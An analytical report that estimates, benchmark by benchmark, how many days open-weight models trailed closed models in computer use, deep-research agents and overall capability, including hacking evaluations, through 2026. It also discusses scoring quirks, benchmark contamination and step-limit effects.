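Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls Claude the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. That claim doesn't cover research agents, several of which already existed. When Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in April 2024, they included code for an agent that let GPT-4V control the mouse and keyboard using only screenshots as input. It completed 5.3% of the tasks. In September, *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) introduced another open agent, Navi, and a similar test for Windows. *Claude Controls Computers* names Cradle, a research agent that completed about 8% of OSWorld's tasks, as the next-best system when Anthropic launched its beta.

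The GPT-4V agent performed poorly and relied on a closed model, but neither disqualifies it as a working equivalent. It performed the same function as Anthropic's beta at least 175 days earlier, so the lag is negative.

It is harder to say whether anyone had already trained an open model to use a computer. Xie and colleagues also tested CogAgent, an open model they list among those built for mobile devices. It completed 1.1% of the tasks using screenshots alone. Since it could hardly operate a desktop computer, it seems fairer to treat it as a precursor.

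### OSWorld and its revision

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with a web browser, office programs, an email program and an image editor. After each attempt, a program checks only the final state of the machine, for example whether the browser still holds Amazon's cookies. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the model passes them by reporting that they are impossible.

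Computer science students who had not seen the tasks completed 72.4% of them, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. Anthropic's beta scored 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% when allowed more steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a score of 38.1% for the model behind Operator.

On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. About ten people had spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. Some checks rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and a model could reasonably either change the empty line between them or leave it alone.

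### The open versions

| Open version | Date | Days after Anthropic's beta | Days after Operator |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OSWorld's GPT-4V agent | April 2024 | −204 to −175 | −297 to −268 |
| Navi | September 2024 | −51 to −22 | −144 to −115 |
| UI-TARS | January 2025 | 71–101 | −22 to 8 |
| OpenCUA-32B | August 2025 | 283–313 | 190–220 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 1 October 2025 | 344 | 251 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 31 March 2026 | 525 | 432 |

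*UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance continued training Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on about 50 billion tokens. The data included screenshots with descriptions, recorded sequences of actions and material from six million online tutorials. The model then attempted tasks on hundreds of virtual machines. People marked its mistakes, supplied the correct actions and showed how to recover from the mistakes. ByteDance used these pairs of good and bad actions for direct preference optimisation, the method that had helped open chat models catch up with ChatGPT. This final stage raised the largest model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%.

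UI-TARS thus beat Anthropic's 14.9% under the same 15-step limit. With 50 steps, it scored 24.6%, against 22.0% for Claude. Two earlier open models fell short of Anthropic's score on their own. A version of CogAgent with the date 20 December 2024 in its name scored 8.1%. Aguvis-72B scored 10.3% alone and 17.0% when GPT-4o, a closed model, did the planning.

One of ByteDance's scoring rules makes the match less certain. Qin and colleagues counted UI-TARS as reporting that a task was impossible if it asked the user for help or never declared the task finished. A model could therefore pass any of the 30 impossible tasks, which are worth 8.1 points, by running out of steps. In the worst case, without any of those points, UI-TARS would have scored 14.6%, slightly less than Claude, but it probably recognised some of the impossible tasks properly. XLANG Lab's later rerun gave it 24.0% with 15 steps,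 which somewhat supports the original result.

XLANG Lab attributes the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers, and considers the public collections too small. A full recipe therefore has to include such recordings. OpenCUA, from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot, probably provides one, since its developers set out to publish their data and code as well as the weights. That recipe covers only the computer-use training, because the OpenCUA models build on existing ones such as Alibaba's Qwen2.

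### Matching Operator

By the launch scores, UI-TARS was 13.5 points behind Operator's model. The difference was much smaller when XLANG Lab tested both on OSWorld-Verified under the same step limits:

| Maximum steps | OpenAI's model (%) | UI-TARS-72B (%) | OpenCUA-32B (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 25.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 27.1 | 34.8 |

OpenCUA-32B beat OpenAI's model at every step limit. These results date from 28 July 2025, but the lag should be measured to OpenCUA's release in August, 190 to 220 days after Operator's release. XLANG Lab tested the model that OpenAI offered to developers, which may have differed from the one in Operator.

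The lag is longer if the target is the original 38.1%. In results dated 1 October 2025, 251 days after Operator's release, OpenCUA-72B scored 39.0% with 15 steps and 45.0% with 100. Other models on the leaderboard passed 38.1% earlier, including AutoGLM-OS-9B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, which scored 47.3% on 18 August. That model could also act by writing code, and Yutori does not mark which models had open weights, so 251 days is an upper limit. The shorter lag is probably fairer, because 38.1% comes from the old version of the test.

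### Step limits, shortcuts and faulty tasks

Changing the step limit can reverse a ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for a newer and much longer test:

| Maximum steps | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 46.7 | 20.3 | 7.1 |
| 300 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 14.4 |
| 500 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.5 led Claude by 26 points with 150 steps, but the two were almost level with 500. This is partly because GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once, while Claude sent them one at a time. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about a third as much as Claude with 150 steps and nearly half as much with 500. An open model can therefore seem closer to the frontier just because the testers allowed more steps.

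A high score on the original OSWorld also does not necessarily mean that a model is good at using a mouse. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, a model could replace much of the clicking with a short program, such as a few lines of Python to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded software for editing spreadsheets even though its scaffold had no tool for running code. In August 2026, the top system on OSWorld-Verified, at 90.2%, was a scaffold that could act by writing code.

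About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, even after the revision. The check for one car rental task required pick-up at noon, although the instructions gave no time. About 10% of the tasks depended on live websites, and the maintainers had changed 10% of the instructions since July 2025. Some of these groups may overlap. A difference of two or three points between models tested months apart is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

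### How far behind open models are in 2026

Anthropic's launch score was about a fifth of the human level. ByteDance beat it within about three months, but OpenAI raised the top score in the same month. The table shows when open models passed the scores of three later Claude models on OSWorld-Verified. It excludes elaborate scaffolds and models that could act by writing code.

| Closed model | Score (%) | First open model found above it | Score (%) | Days between |
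|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (14 May 2025) | 43.9 | OpenCUA-72B (1 October 2025) | 45.0 | 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | 62.9 | Kimi K2.5 (31 January 2026) | 63.3 | 124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 8 March 2026) | 72.1 | Holo3-35B-A3B (31 March 2026) | 80.4 | at least 23 |

The first two Claude dates come from the model version names and may be slightly earlier than the releases. The third is the date of the test result, so the true lag is longer than 23 days.

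The French developer H Company made Holo3-35B-A3B by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models (H Company, *Holo3-35B-A3B*). TestingCatalog's *Holo Company launches Holo3, SOTA Computer Use model* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 31 March. H Company's *Introducing Holo4* reports a score of 77.8% for the model, and two official runs in April averaged 80.4%.

As of 7 August 2026, the best closed model on the leaderboard was Claude Fable 5, with 86.0%. Among models that could not act by writing code, the first closed one to pass Holo3's 80.4% was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, which makes the backward-looking gap 29 days from 7 August. If systems that could write code count, the gap grows to 37 days with Coasty CUA v1, which passed 80.4% on 1 July, or 78 days with a scaffold around Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed it on 21 May. The true gap may be longer still, because the leaderboard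 has no OpenAI model newer than o3 except inside scaffolds.

Counting scaffolds also changes the earlier lags. In October 2025, a scaffold built around GPT-5 scored 69.9% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. Holo3 passed that score 178 days later, so open models were about six months behind the best closed system at that level, although they caught up with single closed models sooner.

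The gap on OSWorld-Verified is narrow partly because scores are already close to the maximum. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026 (*OSWorld*). Its 108 tasks include filing an expense claim and filling in a visa application, and a typical one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Models seldom complete a whole task, so Steel.dev, which compiles the results, ranks them by the share of checkpoints they reach within a task.

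Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, which appeared after both models were already in use, Kimi K2.6 scored 22.1% and Claude scored 41.5%, both with 500 steps and one action at a time. Kimi K2.6 had matched Claude on short, familiar tasks but did not match it on long, new ones.

Its successor, Kimi K3, did much better, scoring 58.3% compared with 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its lag at launch was therefore seven weeks at most, as on Moonshot's own benchmarks. By 3 September, the lag had grown to as much as 98 days, because newer closed models had scored higher and no better open result had appeared. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% after Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading. Kimi K3's score is not from the official leaderboard either, so these comparisons are rough.

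### The lags for computer use

Lags in the row below are measured from Anthropic's beta unless otherwise noted. Measuring from Operator's release would shorten them by 93 days. None of the testers ran the original Claude beta or Operator's model on OSWorld 2.0, so no open model has yet been shown to match either one on a held-out test.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
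|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | −204 to −175 days (OSWorld's GPT-4V agent) | 71–101 days (UI-TARS), or 59 if the December 2024 CogAgent counts | 71–101 days (UI-TARS); for Operator, 190–220 days after its release on a rerun (OpenCUA-32B), or at most 251 on its original score (OpenCUA-72B) | Not measured | Probably 283–313 days (OpenCUA, computer-use training only) |

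## Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent takes a question, searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references. Google launched one on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025. Two days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, released an open imitation, but it ran on a closed OpenAI model. Another seven months passed before an open-weight model beat OpenAI's launch score.

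### How the agents work

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides a deep-research agent's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) says that Google's agent drafts a research plan that the user can change or approve. The agent then searches, reads, starts new searches based on what it has learned, and writes the report.

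One question from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, shows why the agent has to keep revising its searches. The question is which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later appeared in the film *The Last Voyage*. The agent has to recognise the fruits in the painting and compare them with the menu, which it cannot search for until it has worked out which ship the film used.

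A long search can overfill the model's context window. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a scaffold that addresses this by giving the model, at each step, only the question, a running summary of its findings, and its latest action with the result. The model updates the summary before it acts again.

### Scaffolds and trained searchers

A developer can build a deep-research agent with a scaffold alone, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model may choose poor searches or stop too early.

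The alternative is to train the model to search, using the same reinforcement learning on checkable answers that produced reasoning models. In *Search-R1* (2025), a model reasons, writes a query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. The training program masks the retrieved text, ignoring it when adjusting the weights, because the text came from the search engine rather than the model.

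According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model this way on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Google said its agent relied on a new system for directing Gemini's browsing and on Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning and million-token context window. Citron mentions no special training, so Google's first version may have been mostly a scaffold.

### Choosing between the two launches

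The main lags in this section are measured from OpenAI's launch, because OpenAI published test scores and its product was the one Hugging Face set out to copy. Google launched 53 days earlier, so measuring from its launch would add 53 days to each lag.

OpenAI initially offered deep research only to Pro subscribers. Plus subscribers got it on 25 February, and free users got a limited number of queries on 24 April. Hugging Face's version came out 21 days before Plus subscribers could use the original.

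The open project gpt-researcher might count as an even earlier working equivalent. According to *Agents Go Deep*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it was using an agent to search the web in 2023. If that version could revise its searches and write a report with references, it came at least 399 days before OpenAI's launch and 346 days before Google's.

### Open Deep Research

Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's results and publish the scaffold for its own version, Open Deep Research, according to its *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). Strong open models such as DeepSeek's R1 already existed, but OpenAI had disclosed little about the software around its own model.

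The team measured its progress on the GAIA benchmark. Without tools, GPT-4 correctly answers fewer than 7% of the questions in GAIA's public validation set. OpenAI's agent correctly answered 67.36% with one attempt at each question, and Open Deep Research correctly answered 55.15%. The previous best open scaffold, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had scored about 46%.

Most of the improvement came from letting the model write its actions as short programs. When the team had it write them in JSON instead, the same setup scored only 33%. A single program can run twenty searches, while Hugging Face's JSON agent would have needed a separate step for each.

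The agent was still crude. It used a simple text-only browser, taken with few changes from Magentic-One. Several people who tried the online demo reported that it crashed after collecting more text than the model could take. In one case it sent 709,582 tokens to a model with a 128,000-token context window.

Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that Hugging Face's agent used OpenAI's models through an API, though users could adapt it to open-weight ones. Aymeric Roucher, who led the project, said it "worked well" with o1, according to Futurism.

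Later tests show how much the scaffold depended on the model inside it. *HF Open Deep Research*, a page of results from Princeton University, gives these GAIA scores for the same scaffold:

| Model | Weights | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 62.80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 57.58 |
| o4-mini, high setting | Closed | 55.76 |
| o3 | Closed | 32.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 28.48 |
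| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | Open | 28.48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 24.85 |

The two open models scored less than half as much as GPT-5. Some of that difference probably reflects how well each model suited the scaffold, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored only half as much as its predecessor but is unlikely to be only half as good at research. Even GPT-5, released six months after OpenAI's agent, scored below 67.36% in this scaffold.

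Open Deep Research meets the criterion of a working equivalent, with a lag of two days, but fails the other four. Hugging Face trained no model, so it had no new weights or training recipe to release. The agent was tested on public questions and scored 12 points below OpenAI's.

### Open models trained to search

| Open version | Date | Days after OpenAI's launch | Days after Google's launch |
|---|---|---:|---:|
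| Open Deep Research | 4 February 2025 | 2 | 55 |
| Search-R1 (paper) | March 2025 | 27–57 | 80–110 |
| WebThinker (paper) | April 2025 | 58–87 | 111–140 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 17 September 2025 | 227 | 280 |
| DR Tulu | 18 November 2025 | 289 | 342 |

The Search-R1 researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and released the code and the trained models. On seven sets of questions, the larger model did 41% better than standard ways of adding search results to a model's input. The project's description, *Search R1*, presents it as an open alternative to OpenAI's deep-research product. But the models learned to give short answers rather than write reports, so Search-R1 is better treated as a precursor to deep-research agents.

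WebThinker is harder to exclude. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and gave it a report-writing mode guided by a fixed procedure. If they released the weights with their April paper, the lag for trained open weights could be under three months.

Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch on 17 September, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Open-Sources Tongyi DeepResearch, Outperforming OpenAI and DeepSeek Flagship Models* (2025). The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it is relatively cheap to run. Anyone can download it, and Alibaba did substantial training rather than only building a scaffold.

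Alibaba first continued pretraining a Qwen3 base model on examples of agents planning, using tools and making decisions. It then fine-tuned the model on successful searches by other open models and finished with reinforcement learning.

The training needed hard questions whose answers a program could check, and software wrote these too. The software linked facts from the web into a network, picked a group of connected facts and made the clues vaguer until the answer was hard to find. One question starts with an officer who governed a territory in western North America, moves through a commemorative coin and a war, and ends with the name of a cavalry regiment.

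Searching the live web thousands of times is slow and expensive, and websites can fail or change. Alibaba therefore tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia before training on the live web. During training, a program replaced questions that had become too easy with ones the model could solve only some of the time. The team concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the algorithm.

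### Matching OpenAI on GAIA and BrowseComp

OpenAI researchers published BrowseComp in April 2025, two months after deep research launched. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's agent scored 51.5%, a figure used here in place of a launch score.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* compares several models on both tests:

| System | Weights | GAIA (%) | BrowseComp (%) |
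|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI deep research | Closed | 67.4 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | – | 49.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 57.7 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 66.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Open | 70.9 | 43.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, several agents | Open | – | 58.3 |

Tongyi DeepResearch is the earliest open-weight model in this comparison to beat OpenAI's GAIA score, so the lag is at most 227 days. GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in July 2025, fell short of OpenAI's score by 1.4 points, or about two questions. With 166 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so all three systems are statistically tied. If a tie counts as a match, the lag falls to between 149 and 179 days.

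OpenAI found that many of GAIA's answers had leaked online, and it blocked several websites during its own test. An agent that searches the open web could find the answers instead of solving the problems, so scores are comparable only if every tester takes similar precautions.

BrowseComp has enough questions to show a real difference. GLM-4.5 scored about half as much as OpenAI's agent, and even Tongyi DeepResearch scored eight points lower when run as a single agent. Tongyi DeepResearch passed OpenAI's agent only when several copies researched the same question separately and a model combined their reports. That comparison is uneven because OpenAI's agent also improves with more attempts. On GAIA, the OpenAI agent's score rose from 67.36% to 72.57% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. The lag for a single agent on BrowseComp is therefore more than 227 days.

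Both tests also depend on the search engine and on web pages that may change. BrowseComp-Plus instead gives every system the same fixed collection of documents, so testers can change the model while keeping the search tool the same, or the reverse.

### Grading whole reports

A short-answer test doesn't measure whether a report covers the important points, weighs conflicting sources or cites pages that support its claims. OpenAI warned at launch that its agent sometimes invented facts, confused rumours with reliable information and failed to show how uncertain it was. An agent with these faults could still answer a test question correctly.

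Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested agents on four benchmarks that grade long answers. Each question has a rubric, a list of things that a good or bad answer would contain. A language model acting as judge gives a mark J of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the answer fits each item, and the basic score is

S = Σ(w × J) / Σ(positive w)

where w is an item's weight. Suppose a medical question has a weight of 2 for naming the main side effects, 1 for citing a clinical trial and −1 for recommending a dangerous dose. A report that names the side effects, half-meets the second requirement and recommends the dangerous dose scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3, or 50%.

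| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| DR Tulu | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Search-R1 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |

Tongyi DeepResearch had beaten OpenAI's agent on GAIA but trailed it by 15 points here, partly because it did not cite its sources. Like the other earlier open models, it got zero for citations on ScholarQA, which tests summaries of scientific papers. If citations are essential to the technique, as its usual definition suggests, Tongyi DeepResearch does not fully reproduce it. Search-R1 did even worse, scoring below zero on medical questions because the rubrics deduct points for harmful advice.

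DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. Its developers first fine-tuned it on 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning with rubrics that change during training. At each step the model writes several reports on the same question, and another model compares them and proposes new rubric items. One item might reward a useful source that only one report used, and another might penalise copying from web pages word for word, which can give a report undeserved credit for accurate citations. The program drops items on which all the reports get the same mark, since the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 53.9 to 65.6.

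DR Tulu's lead of 0.7 points over OpenAI's agent comes entirely from ScholarQA, a test that Ai2 helped to develop. OpenAI's agent was slightly ahead on the other three tests, HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench, although the researchers ran it on only 100 questions in two of them to save money. The two agents seem roughly equal on this evidence. DR Tulu probably drew level on 25 November 2025, when Ai2 released an improved version, because the scores in Ai2's *DR Tulu* (2025) average only 60.8 across the four tests.

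Ai2 also wrote 47 new questions about disease-causing gene variants. On these, DR Tulu beat Gemini 3 Pro overall and was good at connecting evidence from different sources. But GPT-5 with search scored highest, and the best closed systems more often gave the key fact experts were looking for. A small model can apparently learn to write a well-sourced report before it matches larger models at getting the answer right.

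Shao and colleagues presented these results at a conference in 2026, but the closed systems they tested all date from 2025. The near tie therefore shows that an open model had caught up with OpenAI's first agent, but it doesn't show that open agents are level with the frontier in 2026.

### The lags for deep-research agents

Ai2 released DR Tulu's weights, training data and code, so it meets the full-recipe criterion for post-training. The final reinforcement learning run took about 27,000 chip-hours, or $54,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. Repeating the run exactly would also require two closed OpenAI models, one to write the rubrics and one to grade the reports. The recipe does not cover the pretraining of DR Tulu's base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.

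The row below counts from OpenAI's launch.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-research agents | 2 days (Open Deep Research), or −399 or earlier if gpt-researcher counts | At most 227 days (Tongyi DeepResearch), or 289 if the model must cite its sources (DR Tulu) | At most 227 days on GAIA (Tongyi DeepResearch), or 149–179 if a tie counts (GLM-4.5); more than 227 on BrowseComp with a single agent | Not measured | 289 days (DR Tulu, post-training only) |

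## What comparisons of whole models show about the lag

Several researchers have measured the lag for whole models instead of single techniques. They take a leading open model and count the time since a closed model first did equally well across many tests. Estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

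Averaging a model's scores across tests is misleading if some tests are much harder than others, and few models have taken every test. Epoch AI deals with both problems in its Capabilities Index by using item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. As scaling01 explains, the index gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's predicted score on the test is

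σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is the function that RLHF uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose one test has a difficulty of 140, another has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.1. The predicted scores are:

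| Model's capability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 158 | 86% | 33% |

A model that took only the harder test and scored 33% would therefore get the same capability score as one that took only the easier test and scored 86%. The eight-point difference between the two rows equals the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models in early 2026, and is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

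The index describes each model with a single number, so it hides uneven strengths. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 data and 142.2 in the May 2026 data, although the model had not changed. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same edition of the index.

### Epoch AI's four estimates

| Published | What it covers | Lag | Gap in index points |
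|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Individual tests | About a year | – |
| October 2025 | All subjects, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | All subjects, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | 8 (7 to 11) |
| October 2026 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months | – |

The brackets give 90% ranges. The four estimates measure different things, so the gap may not have closed quickly and then widened again, as the table seems to show from top to bottom.

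Epoch AI made the first estimate, of about a year, before the index existed. According to its October 2025 analysis, the index shows no gap between Llama 3.1-405B and the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. That was less than two months before Epoch AI made the first estimate. Much of the apparent fall from a year to three months probably comes from the change in how the lag was measured.

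The rise from October 2025 to May 2026 is also weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI announced the earlier figure as three months but had calculated 3.5. The later figure of four months is well within the range for the earlier estimate.

Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends heavily on the rule for catching up. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release 153 days earlier, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule it counts as level with closed models that scored somewhat higher and came out after Gemini 3 Pro.

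Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure in a different way. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. Mozilla's fit implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is

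log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models, which would mean that they are catching up. But a forecast based on two fitted growth rates is fragile, because one strong release, open or closed, could change them.

### The lag in hacking ability

Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability using a separate index of about 15 cybersecurity tests. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The best open model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which according to Epoch AI had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier.

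AISI uses its own tasks to test models' hacking ability. In July 2026, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2, which matched models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website.

The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it could not carry out the next step or lost track of a long plan.

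AISI warned in July that the narrowing might not last, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had seen. By December, an open model had matched a closed model that came after those jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new networks. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of roughly five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July.

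### Timing each score separately

A 2026 study measured the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks instead of combining them into an index. It set a series of thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and recorded the time from when the first closed model reached a threshold to when the first open model did. This produced about 110 usable intervals.

For example, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass several thresholds, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to pass some of them, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. The researchers plotted this lag at January 2025, when the gap closed, so the measure is backward-looking.

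On the nine public tests, open models were roughly four to six months behind. On the eight private tests, whose questions are not openly available, the lag was eight to ten months. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The two sets have no tests in common, so the matching trends are some evidence that the growth is real.

The threshold method tends to give longer lags than looking only at a new model's overall score. Suppose closed models reach 50% on a test in January, 55% in March and 60% in May. The best open model stays at 45% until July, when a new one scores 60%. The threshold method gives gaps of six, four and two months, an average of four. Judged only by its final score, the new model is two months behind. The average is longer because it includes how long people who relied on open models had waited for one that could score 50% or 55%.

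The researchers warn of several errors, most of which would make the gap look too large. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and small hosting faults can lower those models' scores. The first model to pass a threshold also often got there with a lucky score. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score.

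Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and testers had sent questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests to closed models through their APIs. Either exposure could raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the measured lag. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 also come from the models' own developers. In the researchers' audit, only six of the 17 tests had a single independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way.

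### Public and private tests

Contamination, or having a test's questions in the training data, can happen by accident when someone posts the questions on a website from which the developer later collects data. A developer can also raise a public score without using any of the test's questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build training exercises that closely resemble the test's tasks.

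Closed labs can do the same, so this shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more or benefit more from it. The threshold study suggests that closed labs have more varied data and business customers, and focus relatively less on test scores. It also suggests, while calling this speculation, that the gap on real work is larger than even the private tests show.

A US government evaluation gives more direct evidence. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, so it could not pick tests afterwards to make the model look bad.

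| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

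DeepSeek V4 Pro was five points behind Claude on the public software test and 16 behind on the private one. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain this, because CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

But secrecy cannot explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 points behind Claude on the hacking test, which is public. The private tests also contain fewer exam-style questions, the kind open models do best on, so it is hard to separate the effect of contamination from that of subject matter.

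CAISI uses a method similar to Epoch AI's, but it estimates a difficulty for every question and uses the same slope for all questions. Its scale works like chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high.

Z.ai's next model did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. GPT-5.2 was released 187 days (6.1 months) earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released 131 days (4.3 months) earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of only 19 to 61 days. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a private benchmark, well below the older Opus 4.6.

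The fall in the lag from eight months to six between the two evaluations may not be real progress. The second evaluation lists no results for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been especially weak.

### Kimi K3 on five yardsticks

Several groups tested Kimi K3 within weeks of its launch in July 2026, and its lag depended mostly on which test they used.

| Yardstick | Kimi K3's position | Lag |
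|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's four tests of agents | Above Claude Fable 5 | At most 37 days |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 37–49 days |
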